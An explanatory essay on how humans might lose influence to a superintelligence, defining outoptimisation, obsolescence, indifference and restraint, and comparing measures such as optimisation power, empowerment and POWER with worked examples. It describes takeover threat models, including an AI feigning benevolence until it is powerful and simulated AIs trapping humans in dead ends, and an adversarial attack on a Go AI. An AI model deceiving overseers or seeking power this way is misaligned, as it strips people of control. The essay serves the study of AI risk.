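# How people could lose influence to a superintelligence: being outoptimised and being ignored

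## The question and the terms it uses

A *superintelligence* is a system far more capable than any person or human organisation at nearly all tasks that need thought. None exists as of October 2026. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked for decades what would happen to people if someone built one. Part of that question is whether people would keep their influence, meaning that their choices would still affect how things turn out. A superintelligence might pursue a goal that conflicts with what people want, and be better at achieving it. It might do people's work so well that nobody needs them. Or it might ignore them while it rebuilds the world they live in. Whether being ignored is milder than being beaten depends on some distinctions that are easier to draw first in a case without machines.

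### A town and its river

Suppose a few thousand people live in a town on a river. The river waters their fields and turns a mill, where farmers from the whole valley bring their grain. Every spring a council decides how to divide the water.

*Influence* is how far an outcome depends on what people choose, so that a different choice would have led to a different outcome. Suppose a river floods one spring because snow in the hills melts faster than usual, and the water sweeps away a mill. Nobody intended the flood, and the river does not adapt to what people do. If the council raises a levee, the water still rises as high as the snowmelt takes it, and the levee either holds or fails. The height of the levee, which the council settled years earlier, therefore affects who drowns. Influence is always over something in particular. The council has no influence over the snow, but it has a good deal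 over how many streets flood.

The town might also have a rival, a city further up the valley that wants the same water for its own fields and employs better engineers and lawyers. The town deepens its intake, and the city moves its diversion upstream. The town goes to court, but the city has already bought the older water rights. The city has planned for every reply the town can think of, so whichever one the town picks, it gets the amount of water the city planned.

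The city is an *optimiser*, something that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering. This usage follows *Optimization* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. *Optimisation power* is how small a target an optimiser can hit among all the ways things could have gone, and Yudkowsky measures it in bits. As a rule of thumb, he suggests thinking of a thing as an optimiser when it is easier to predict the result from its goals than from its inner workings. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict that it will win far more easily than they can predict its moves. But the only way to predict where billiard balls will stop is normally to follow them through every collision. The river is like the billiard balls in this respect. The city is like Deep Blue, because a farmer who has no idea what its next lawsuit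 will be can still guess who will end up with the water.

This rule applies whether or not the optimiser is conscious. Yudkowsky means it to cover natural selection, which has no mind. He adds that dismissing an AI as merely mechanical does not make a person any safer if the AI's actions would kill everybody.

A stronger optimiser has *outoptimised* people when it settles an outcome they are also trying to settle, so that their choices no longer affect that outcome. The city has outoptimised the town over the water. The town could also lose its influence without any quarrel over water. Suppose the city opens a steam mill and grinds the valley's grain at half the price, so the farmers stop coming to the town. A few years later, the villages ask the city's engineers to share out the spring water because the engineers do it better, and the council still meets but has nothing left to decide.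 This is *obsolescence*, the state of no longer being needed for work or decisions, whether or not there is a conflict.

In a third version, there is no city, and a company builds a dam in the hills to power a smelter. Its engineers compare sites by cost and power output, without considering the town. When the reservoir fills, the riverbed below it dries out. The company is as much an optimiser as the city was, but it shows *indifference* to the townspeople, which means it has no preference about what happens to them while still acting on the world they live in. The dry riverbed is a *side effect*, a change that an optimiser causes without trying to cause or avoid it. If the cheapest site had been in the next valley, the town would have kept its river by luck.

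In the last case, a guardian controls the dam. Her forecasts are better than the council's, and she wants the town to do well, but she leaves the gates alone. If the council plants the wrong crop, the crop fails. *Restraint* means being able to steer human affairs, caring how they go, and choosing not to steer them. All three conditions must hold at once. If the gates have jammed, the guardian is powerless, and if she stops caring, she is as indifferent as the builder, even when she happens to leave the town alone.

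### Two things under the name of neglect

Neither the builder nor the guardian steers the town's affairs. The general word for this is *neglect*, which covers both indifference and restraint. In an ordinary year, the townspeople might not be able to tell which of the two they are living under, because either way they see a powerful party upstream that leaves them alone.

The guardian and the builder act differently when circumstances change. If a flood is about to drown the town, the guardian has a reason to close the gates and the builder has none. If the smelter could use another tenth of the river, the builder takes it, while the guardian would first ask what the town would lose. So "it would leave us alone" can mean either that the system would care enough to hold back or that people would happen not to be in the way. Much of the disagreement about whether being ignored would be good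 or bad for people seems to come from one side picturing the guardian and the other the builder.

Watching the system's behaviour may not settle the matter either. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, since anyone who destroyed it would keep it from reaching its goals. A builder who needs the town's permits until the dam is finished has the same reason to act like a guardian in the meantime. (This builder is no longer ignoring the town, of course. It is managing the town for as long as the town can stop it, and what it lacks is any concern for the town afterwards.)

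### Survival, satisfaction and influence

Whether the town's people survive, whether they get what they want, and whether their choices still make a difference are separate questions. The flood can kill people whose decisions about the levee mattered a great deal. People can also lose influence without losing everything else, since the city can outoptimise the town completely and still leave it plenty of water if a prosperous neighbour happens to suit the city's plan.

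Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) gives a clearer example. A very powerful AI wants a certain person to make at least $1,000,000. It knows the person's mind and surroundings well enough to predict that they will make $999,750 without its help. So it gives them $250, and they earn the rest exactly as they would have anyway. If the person also wanted a million dollars, and they end up alive and satisfied, how much influence did they have over the result?

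Yudkowsky contrasts two answers. On the first, the AI contributed 0.025 per cent of the million and the person contributed the rest, because they would have had only $250 if they had stopped working after the gift. On the second, if the person had been going to stop working, the AI would have foreseen it and given them the whole million, so their work made no difference to whether they got it.

The two answers differ over what to hold fixed when imagining the person working less. If the gift stays at $250, the total is $250 plus whatever the person earns. If the AI's aim stays fixed, the gift changes with the forecast, and the total is $1,000,000 for any earnings up to that sum. The second approach fits the definition of influence better, because the AI's response is part of what would have happened if the person had worked less. It can seem wrong at first, because it implies that an AI can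 give more money and take away less influence. If an AI's general policy is to give the person a flat $1,000,000, and the person earns $999,750 on top, the gift is four thousand times as large, but every dollar earned now adds a dollar to the total. If the AI instead chose that gift so that the person would end up with exactly $1,999,750, the person would again have no influence over the total, even though the gift and the final balance would be the same.

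One objection is that the second answer relies on a disputed view in decision theory. It treats the AI's earlier forecast as depending on the person's decision. Yudkowsky explicitly links this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the choice, and philosophers still disagree about it. But the example doesn't need this view. If the AI instead waits until the end of the year and then tops up the account to a million, the example involves no forecast, and the total is plainly the same even if the person does nothing.

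Yudkowsky himself raises the other objection, that it seems strange to mind *why* the AI gave the money when the money is the same. He replies that people sometimes care only about the result and sometimes also about how they reached it. Someone trying to cure cancer should not care who cures it, but someone who wants to steer their own life can't get what they want by being handed the finished result. This reply will not persuade a reader who has no such wish, and it doesn't need to. Whether people have influence is a separate question from how much they should value it, and the person with the topped-up account lacks influence however much it is worth.

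### Where the question comes from

The statistician Irving John Good gave the classic account of how machines could surpass people in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with individual people, whereas a superintelligence must also outdo organisations. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

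Under that condition, people keep control of the machine by asking it how to do so, which means their influence depends on its disposition and no longer on their own ability. Good did not follow this up, and on the whole he was hopeful. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. To value the machine, he started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million Keyneses, a "megakeynes", though he conceded that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. The machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but he also raised "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant", a form of obsolescence that involves no battle.

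B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent one could be had for twice the cost. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

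Good says little about the machine's builder in his pages on its value. He describes the machine as either docile or not, and people as fearing it, respecting it or perhaps loving it. Yudkowsky made indifference the central concern, most memorably in a line to the effect that the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but they are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Yudkowsky and colleagues developed the idea under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". They argued that human survival requires scarce resources for which an AI may have other uses, and that this danger is more plausible than the robot rebellion of science fiction, in which machines come to resent their low status.

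A year before that paper, Yudkowsky's post *Free to Optimize* described a superintelligence that stays out of people's way, and presented it as something to hope for. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, he observes, because they know that gravity doesn't adapt itself to individuals. They learn how it works and use it. He suggests that a superintelligence might help people in a similar way, by giving them a world with better rules and otherwise leaving them alone. This hope is consistent with his fear of being ignored in the 2010 paper, because the AI in the paper disregards human welfare, whereas the AI in the post improves the rules for people's sake and stays out of their affairs for the same reason.

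## How optimisation power and human influence can be measured

Researchers have proposed ways to measure how strongly a system steers the world and how much influence people keep. Both are usually measured in bits, but they are different quantities, and one can fall to a fraction of its value while the other stays the same.

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky describes his measure briefly in *Optimization* and at more length in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by the optimiser's own preferences and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes. If the number of outcomes is finite, we can count those that rank at least as high as the one the optimiser achieved, including that one, and divide by the total number. This gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well or better. The optimisation power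 in bits is the base-two logarithm of this fraction's reciprocal, which is the number of times 1 has to double to reach the reciprocal.

If there are eight possible outcomes and an optimiser gets the second best, two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good. Halving 1 twice gives a quarter, so the optimiser exerted 2 bits of optimisation power. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, and the worst 0, because every outcome is at least as good as it. A result that only one outcome in a million can match scores about 20 bits, since halving 1 twenty times gives one in 1,048,576.

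Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because the raw fractions quickly become too small to work with easily. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Bits can also be added across unrelated matters. An optimiser that hits a quarter of the possibilities in one matter (2 bits) and an eighth in an unrelated one (3 bits) has hit a thirty-second of the combined possibilities (5 bits).

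The ranking of outcomes must be based on something other than the result being measured. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so an observer who could decide afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that sequence would measure 30 bits of optimisation where there was only luck. To prevent this, Yudkowsky requires a supposed preference to improve predictions by more bits than it takes to state. He accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, and offers the measure as a standard for judging rougher methods.

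### What the bits leave out

One early complaint in the comments on *Optimization* was that the measure depends only on the result, not on the resources used. A program that tries every possibility and keeps the best one therefore gets the highest possible score, however long it takes. Yudkowsky's post had already partly answered this. To measure *intelligence*, he suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. On that basis, he calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though human engineers can't yet build a butterfly.

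Readers had the same argument in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post by Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk. One saw no point in a measure that gives full marks to a brain-dead algorithm. Another replied that the result already reflects the time taken. If somebody is going to smash an AI in a year, and it spends that year on an exhaustive search, it achieves nothing and scores zero. This reply seems right as long as the score is for a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline, and not for a program in the abstract. The whole system is what matters for who steers the future, because the town on the river loses its water however much the city spent on lawyers.

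A measure of who gets their way should also count advantages other than cleverness, such as wealth, power and cooperation. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* remarked that wealth and power let people reach unlikely goals, which is a problem for anyone trying to define intelligence but not for this kind of measure. Yudkowsky notes in the comments on *Optimization* that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, so the optimiser on the human side of a contest may be a whole civilisation.

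Armstrong's own objection was that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only a tiny bit better, and he thought such an AI was "not one to fear". Several commenters attributed this to the problem being solved. If half of all solutions already deliver 99 per cent of the possible value, one bit of optimisation is enough to get that much, and another hundred bits will hardly help. That explains how Armstrong's case can arise, but his objection still holds, because a gap in bits doesn't show how much the weaker side has lost. Yudkowsky gives an example of the reverse, in which a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes only one bit by his measure.

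A natural fix is to use utilities, numbers for how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews two attempts, and neither works, because utilities have no natural zero or unit. The first attempt measures each outcome's utility from the worst outcome on the list, so adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening changes the score. In the second, doubling every utility also doubles the number of bits, even though the preferences haven't changed.

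The choice of what to count causes more trouble than either of these. If somebody doubles the list of possible outcomes by adding ones that rank below the result, the optimiser's score rises by one bit even though it has done nothing more. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces plain counting with a default distribution, meaning the probability each outcome would have had if the optimiser had not acted. A score of two bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a one-in-four chance of happening without the optimiser. This is easier to interpret, but somebody still has to supply the default. One commenter called that "the entire problem", and imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One gives whoever presses it their favourite of all possible worlds, and the other gives them a taco. Under this measure, pressing the first counts as far more optimisation.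 The commenter added that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score can depend more on a person's surroundings than on the person.

Another reader worried that the measure depends on ignorance, since someone who fully understood an optimiser would not be surprised by anything it did. Commenters replied that the surprise is relative to a world without the optimiser, and an observer can work that out even while knowing the optimiser exists. That seems a fair reply, but it again relies on a description of the world without the optimiser, and nobody in the discussion gave a general rule for writing one. In practice, a figure in bits is meaningful only alongside a stated list of outcomes and a stated default. Comparing two optimisers over the same list is much safer than comparing figures from different problems.

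### Influence as a channel

Measuring optimisation power means comparing the actual outcome with a ranking, but measuring influence requires only a comparison between what follows one choice and what would have followed another. The closest measure to this idea is *empowerment*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the most information an agent could send from its actuators (its muscles or motors) to its own sensors through the environment. This is like a person leaving a message for their later self using only their effects on the world. The more distinct messages could get through, the more the person can change through their actions.

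The mathematics comes from the theory of noisy telegraph and telephone lines. The *entropy* of a quantity measures, in bits, how uncertain it is. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip whose result is certain has an entropy of 0. Learning what an agent did usually reduces the uncertainty about what happens next, and the size of that reduction is the *mutual information* between action and outcome. It depends on how the agent tends to act, and it is zero if the agent always does the same thing, because the action was already known. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any pattern of action can produce, which is called the *channel capacity* from actions to later states.

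*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that if each action has exactly one result, the formula reduces to the base-two logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The first illustration of the idea was an agent in a maze of squares, which at each step could move north, south, east or west or stay where it was. Five steps allow 3,125 different sequences, but on open ground these end on only 61 different squares, which gives 5.9 bits of empowerment. In a corridor they end on even fewer. An agent with many possible actions therefore has little empowerment if most of them lead to the same result.

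Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. Klyubin and colleagues compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. A citizen who never votes therefore keeps whatever influence the vote carries. The measure counts only effects that the agent can later perceive, so it omits any influence a person has on things they never find out about. The result also depends on how far ahead one looks and which parts of the future one includes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the second choice explicit by adding a "sensor", which selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. For the town on the river, a sensor covering the water level would give a different figure from one covering the price of grain.

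A high or low score does not show whether people survive or get what they want. Salge and colleagues write that, by this measure, an agent with zero empowerment is as good as dead. A living prisoner who can change nothing they will ever perceive therefore scores zero, the same as someone who has died.

The gap between influence and satisfaction is just as wide. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a robot that can make either of two sets of controls work for a person. With the first set, the person can flip one of seven toggles, or none, at each of three steps. That makes eight options three times over, or 9 bits, but the toggles have no bearing on anything the person wants. With the second set, the person can reach whichever of four goals they happen to have, at any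 of the three steps, or reach none of them. That makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is more than twice as high with the useless controls. (Language models drafted the paper's text and worked out its derivations while one of the authors steered, but a reader can check this example by hand.)

### Averaging over many goals

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues defined a measure that does include goals in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They call it POWER, in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word. A goal here is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every state the world could be in. For each of many possible goals, one works out the best the agent could do from its present state if it had that goal. POWER is the average of those results, after some rescaling:

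POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the present state, R(s) is its reward, and V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

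Suppose an agent can move once, into one of several states, and must then stay there. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If only one state is available, the agent's POWER is 1/2. With two it is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers, and with three it is 3/4. More options give more POWER, but each one adds less than the one before. Like optimisation power, POWER depends on a choice somebody has to make, in this case which goals to average over and how to weight them. Later experiments computed POWER for a simulated human and a simulated AI in the same environment.

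### Ten switches

A constructed example shows how these measures can differ. A room has ten two-way switches, which makes 1,024 possible arrangements. A person has a preferred position for each switch and ranks the arrangements by how many switches are in that position. If they control all ten switches, they can produce any of the 1,024 arrangements, so they have 10 bits of influence. If they then set every switch as they like, they get the best of the 1,024 arrangements, so their achieved optimisation is also 10 bits.

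Now a machine takes over four of the switches, setting them before the person acts and leaving them fixed. The person can still set the other six, which gives 64 reachable arrangements and 6 bits of influence. How well things turn out for the person also depends on how the machine set its four.

| The machine's four switches | Switches right in the end | Arrangements at least as good | Achieved optimisation | Person's influence |
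|---|---|---|---|---|
| All set against the person's wishes | 6 | 386 of 1,024 | 1.4 bits | 6 bits |
| Jammed at random, with two right by luck | 8 | 56 of 1,024 | 4.2 bits | 6 bits |
| All set as the person wishes | 10 | 1 of 1,024 | 10 bits | 6 bits |

The figure of 386 is the number of arrangements with at least six switches right: 210 with six, 120 with seven, 45 with eight, 10 with nine and 1 with all ten. The person facing the hostile machine makes no mistakes, but setting the ten switches by coin toss would do at least as well 38 per cent of the time. In the last row, the person gets everything they want but has no more influence than in the first row.

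The dispute over defaults also applies here. The table gives all 1,024 arrangements equal weight, as though nobody had touched the switches. Someone who took the hostile machine's settings as given would count only the 64 arrangements still possible. Six right is the best of those, so the same result would score 6 bits instead of 1.4. Both figures are valid, but 1.4 bits measures how things went for the person, while 6 bits measures how well they used the options they had left.

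POWER gives a different answer again, and it depends on what we assume about the person's goals. Here the person sets the switches once and lives with the result. If each of the 1,024 arrangements has its own random reward between 0 and 1, losing four switches lowers the person's POWER only from 0.999 to 0.985, because the best of 64 random arrangements is usually almost as good as the best of 1,024. If instead each position of each switch has its own random value, and the reward for an arrangement is the average over the ten switches, POWER falls from 0.67 to 0.60. No control at all would give 0.50, so the person has lost four-tenths of the advantage that control gave them. The second assumption seems closer to ordinary human needs, since a free choice of curtains doesn't make up for having no water, but we can't confirm it by studying the switches alone.

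These figures assume that the machine's settings stay fixed whatever the person does. If the machine follows the person's instructions about its four switches, the person controls those switches through the machine, and their influence goes back up to 10 bits. POWER also depends on whether the machine knows the person's goal. Under the second assumption, a machine that learns each goal and sets its four switches against it leaves the person with a POWER of 0.53, while one that sets them in the goal's favour leaves them with 0.67. (This can't happen in the comparison by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, because the robot has no access to the person's goal.) Empowerment stays at 6 bits with both machines, because the person can't change those four switches by acting differently.

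### One unreliable switch

Influence can also shrink without disappearing. Suppose one switch works, except that a random fault flips it 11 per cent of the time. The person still gets the position they chose 89 per cent of the time, but by the channel measure they have lost half their influence. The capacity of the switch is 1 bit minus the entropy of the fault, which is 0.5 bit at this fault rate. The loss is large because the fault is unpredictable. If the person knew which settings would fail, they could reverse those in advance and lose nothing. The half-bit figure strictly applies to many uses of the switch, so for a decision that someone makes only once, the 89 per cent is probably more useful.

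If the fault occurs half the time, the position of the switch doesn't depend on what the person chose, and the capacity is zero. If it occurs every time, the capacity is back to a full bit, because a person who knows that the switch works backwards can choose the opposite. A stuck switch has zero capacity, even if it is stuck in the position the person wanted. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives the general rule that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state.

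A person who doesn't know that the switch works backwards still decides the outcome, but gets the wrong result every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a version of this with two goals. With working controls, the person gets the goal they are pursuing 90 per cent of the time. If somebody swaps the two outcomes, the person never gets it. Yet an observer who sees only the outcomes learns 0.9 bits about which goal the person was pursuing, both before and after the swap. To get what they want, people need to have actions that make a difference and to know what those actions do.

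The calculations for the ten switches and the single switch did not require any figure for the machine's capability. Even if the machine could manage a million switches perfectly, the person keeps six of the ten if its actions reach only four. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly observed that skill counts for nearly everything in chess, less in blackjack and nothing in fair roulette. A superintelligence would have no edge over a child at fair roulette unless it could tamper with the wheel. The calculation of influence also leaves out the machine's attitude, though this may well affect how many switches it takes and whether it accepts instructions about them. If an enemy, a well-wisher and a robot moving furniture each put the same four switches out of the person's control, the person has 6 bits left in every case.

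## When a stronger optimiser wants a different outcome

The machine in the ten-switch example left the person six switches because it set its own four and ignored what the person did. A machine that optimises for a particular result has no reason to ignore people's choices. It can observe them and respond, and a good enough response cancels the effect of a choice that people were still free to make.

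### How a reply cancels a choice

Suppose a person turns a pointer to any of eight marks on a dial, numbered 0 to 7, and a machine can then turn it further round by any number of marks. The machine's goal is to get the pointer to 3. If the person chooses 1, the machine adds two, and if the person chooses 6, it adds five. The person had 3 bits of influence over the pointer before the machine arrived. They can still turn it to any mark, but they now have no influence over where it ends up because the machine always moves it to 3.

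For this to work, the machine must know or forecast the person's choice, have a reply to every possible choice, and make that reply before the result is final. A machine that is fast enough can do this even if it forecasts poorly, because it can wait to see what the person does.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), worked out how many replies are enough. He published the answer in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the *law of requisite variety*, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. Assume that under any single reply, different disturbances lead to different results. Then the number of possible results can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of replies. In bits, this becomes a subtraction:

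variety of results ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of replies

Ashby's theory covers regulators such as thermostats, which hold a room at one temperature while the weather changes. In a contest, people's choices take the place of the weather. If the machine at the dial has only two replies, leaving the pointer alone or moving it four marks on, there must be at least four possible results, so the person keeps at least 2 of their 3 bits. But if the machine's goal is only to make the pointer stop somewhere from 0 to 3, two replies are enough to guarantee that, and the person only decides which of those four marks it stops on.

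Ashby's law sets the minimum range of responses an optimiser needs to cancel all human influence on an outcome, however intelligent it is. But the law doesn't guarantee that people keep any influence. The optimiser could prevent human actions instead of responding to them, for example by locking the room before the person reaches the dial. It could also pursue an aim that few human choices affect.

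People have a defence that works against any forecaster. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match. A person who tosses a fair coin and hides it will win half the time against any opponent, however intelligent, but the coin decides the result rather than the person. Similarly, if a machine mispredicts one choice in ten, whether the person picks heads or tails, it loses one game in ten, but the person can't pick which one. So control that the machine lacks doesn't automatically return to people, because some of it is left to chance.

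### A human and an AI in a maze

In the dial example, the machine cares where the pointer stops. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied what happens when the two sides' goals are unrelated. They put a simulated human and a simulated AI in a small grid and computed the POWER of each, meaning how well it could do from its position on average over many goals.

They first gave the human a random goal and worked out its best way of moving around while the AI wandered at random, as if it were part of nature. Then they froze the human's behaviour, because they expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that human behaviour will seem fixed. They gave the AI an unrelated goal and worked out its best behaviour against the frozen human. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and averaged the results for every combination of positions.

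Harris and Suo's first grid for two agents had nine squares, and the agents could pass through each other. The human's POWER was highest when it stood in the centre and the AI stood in a corner. The two agents' POWER had a correlation of about −0.5 across positions, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. They call this misalignment by default, because unrelated goals were enough to produce it. To bring the POWER correlation up to zero, they had to make the agents' goals agree slightly, with a correlation of about 0.2.

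The effect also appeared in a maze of 31 squares, which has 961 combinations of positions. When both agents cared mainly about the next step or so, the correlation was −0.54. In one comparison with the human on the same square, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where it had more ways to go.

The AI's options matter even to a human who can walk straight through it, apparently because each goal put a separate random value on every combination of the two positions, so the human always cared where the AI was. Suppose the human has two possible moves and the AI can only stay put. The human takes the better of two random values between 0 and 1, which averages 0.67. If the AI might go to either of two squares and the human can't tell which, each of the human's moves is worth the average of two random values, and the better of the two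 moves then averages about 0.62. The AI needs no skill to cause this loss, so by this reasoning an AI moving at random would leave a short-sighted human about as badly off as an optimal one would.

The AI's skill matters more once the agents can get in each other's way. Harris and Suo added a rule that the two could never occupy the same square. This weakened the conflict between short-sighted agents, from −0.54 to −0.45, because both did worse side by side and so preferred to keep apart. But it strengthened the conflict between agents that cared about the distant future, from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI now had the most POWER where it could shut the human into a dead-end corridor, and the human had much less POWER there. This option appeared fairly abruptly as the researchers made the agents more patient.

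This is early theory, and the setup favours the AI. The human learned to move in a world without a purposeful AI and could never adjust, while the AI could study the human's exact behaviour. The maze also had fewer than a thousand states, so we can't estimate from it how large the loss would be in a real contest. The experiments do show that a far-sighted optimiser can gain from limiting someone whose goals are merely different from its own. Harris and Suo followed them with an open-source toolkit, POWERplay.

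### What a rook is worth

Chess players can express a gap in skill in pieces, because the stronger side can start with fewer. They measure skill by Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 per cent. An international master is typically rated around 2400, and a strong grandmaster around 2600. Volunteers on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, have trained versions of it to play people while starting without a knight, a rook or a queen.

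In November 2025, the chess engine Leela played slow games against players at a club in Jerusalem, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move and prize money for humans who won or drew. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the engine played 31 games without one of its rooks. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, and used only a few minutes of thinking time per game. Every human who won played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another engine, and some lost despite playing with 90 per cent or more.

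From these games, the project estimates that a slow match would be even at rook odds for a player rated about 2400, and at knight odds for one rated about 2600. The knight estimate is less certain because it rests on few slow games. In January 2025, grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading a slow match at knight odds 4–3 with one game left, according to a TalkChess forum post (2025). An earlier TalkChess thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024), gives his rating as 2473. At a faster speed, 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman won only two games and drew two out of 18, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

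Computer rating lists put the best engines at around 3600, on a scale only loosely tied to the human one. If we take that rating at face value, a knight makes up for a gap of about 1,000 points and a rook for about 1,200. Without the extra knight, a player 1,000 points behind would expect to score about one point in 300 games. The value of each further piece is less certain. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) values a unit of material (roughly a pawn) at 70 rating points, which would make rook odds about 110 points easier for the human than knight odds. The Jerusalem estimates put the difference at 200 points.

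Time to think matters even more. In three-minute games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the engine won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, performing like a player rated 2909. In the slower Jerusalem games it performed at 2321, nearly 600 points lower. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds versions on his home computers, has since offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat the engine over 30 fast games in which it starts without its queen and its opponent starts without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won by 20 points to 14 after trailing on the first day.

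Humans who lose these games often start from a position that textbooks would call winning. The engine complicates the position, and the human makes small mistakes and gradually loses the extra material. In the queen-for-knight games, beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average. So a head start protects people best when they can use it to win quickly, because a long contest gives the stronger side more chances to catch up.

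A disadvantage can also be too large for any amount of skill to overcome. In chess, any competent amateur with a king and queen can force checkmate against a lone king, even against perfect defence. An AI that began with no money, machines or legal rights, facing a civilisation that held all of them, might be in a similar position to the lone king. Or its disadvantage might be one that a much stronger player could overcome, like starting a game without a rook. We can't determine which from chess, and unlike a chess player, the AI might also persuade some people on the other side to work for it.

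### The blind spot in Go

A weaker player can sometimes win without a head start. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of their games. Although it didn't play Go well in general, it lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly judged to be safe, and then captured the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and used it to win 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play.

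KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), several of the same researchers tested three kinds of defence. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

An optimiser can therefore be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit. But the researchers found KataGo's weakness by letting their attacker play a fixed copy of it repeatedly. The roles were reversed in the Harris and Suo experiment, where the AI practised against a human opponent who stayed fixed. In both cases, the side that could study an unchanging opponent had a large advantage. People might get that chance with an AI they hold in a laboratory, but they are less likely to get it with one that is already at large, learns from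 each loss, and needs to win only once.

### Luck, secrets and open rules

Unlike ordinary life, chess and Go involve no chance or hidden information, and neither player can change the rules. Each of these differences affects how much a gap in skill matters.

Luck and hidden information reduce a stronger optimiser's advantage in any single round but don't remove it. Pluribus, a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, but it took 10,000 hands to show its advantage. Someone playing Pluribus has a fair chance of winning one hand, but not of coming out ahead over a year of daily play.

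Either side can benefit when the rules don't fix which moves are allowed. People can unplug a computer, a kind of move that chess rules out. But a machine can look for moves that people never listed, and then people can only guess how many replies it has, a number needed to apply Ashby's law.

Some parts of the future may be out of reach for any forecaster. In a *chaotic* system, small errors in measuring the present grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely makes the starting error about ten doublings smaller, which extends the forecast by only about twenty days. A millionfold improvement extends it by about forty. Weather forecasts become random after about 15 days for this reason, as the Hindustan Times notes in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Missing data also limits forecasters,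 since no amount of reasoning will recover a conversation that left no trace.

These limits constrain forecasting more than control. A thermostat holds a room's temperature without a weather forecast because it reacts to changes. Similarly, an optimiser that can't foresee what people will do next month can still react when they do it, or choose an aim that doesn't depend on it. When chaos does prevent the optimiser from controlling the outcome, people usually can't control it either, so the outcome depends on luck.

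### Near the ceiling already?

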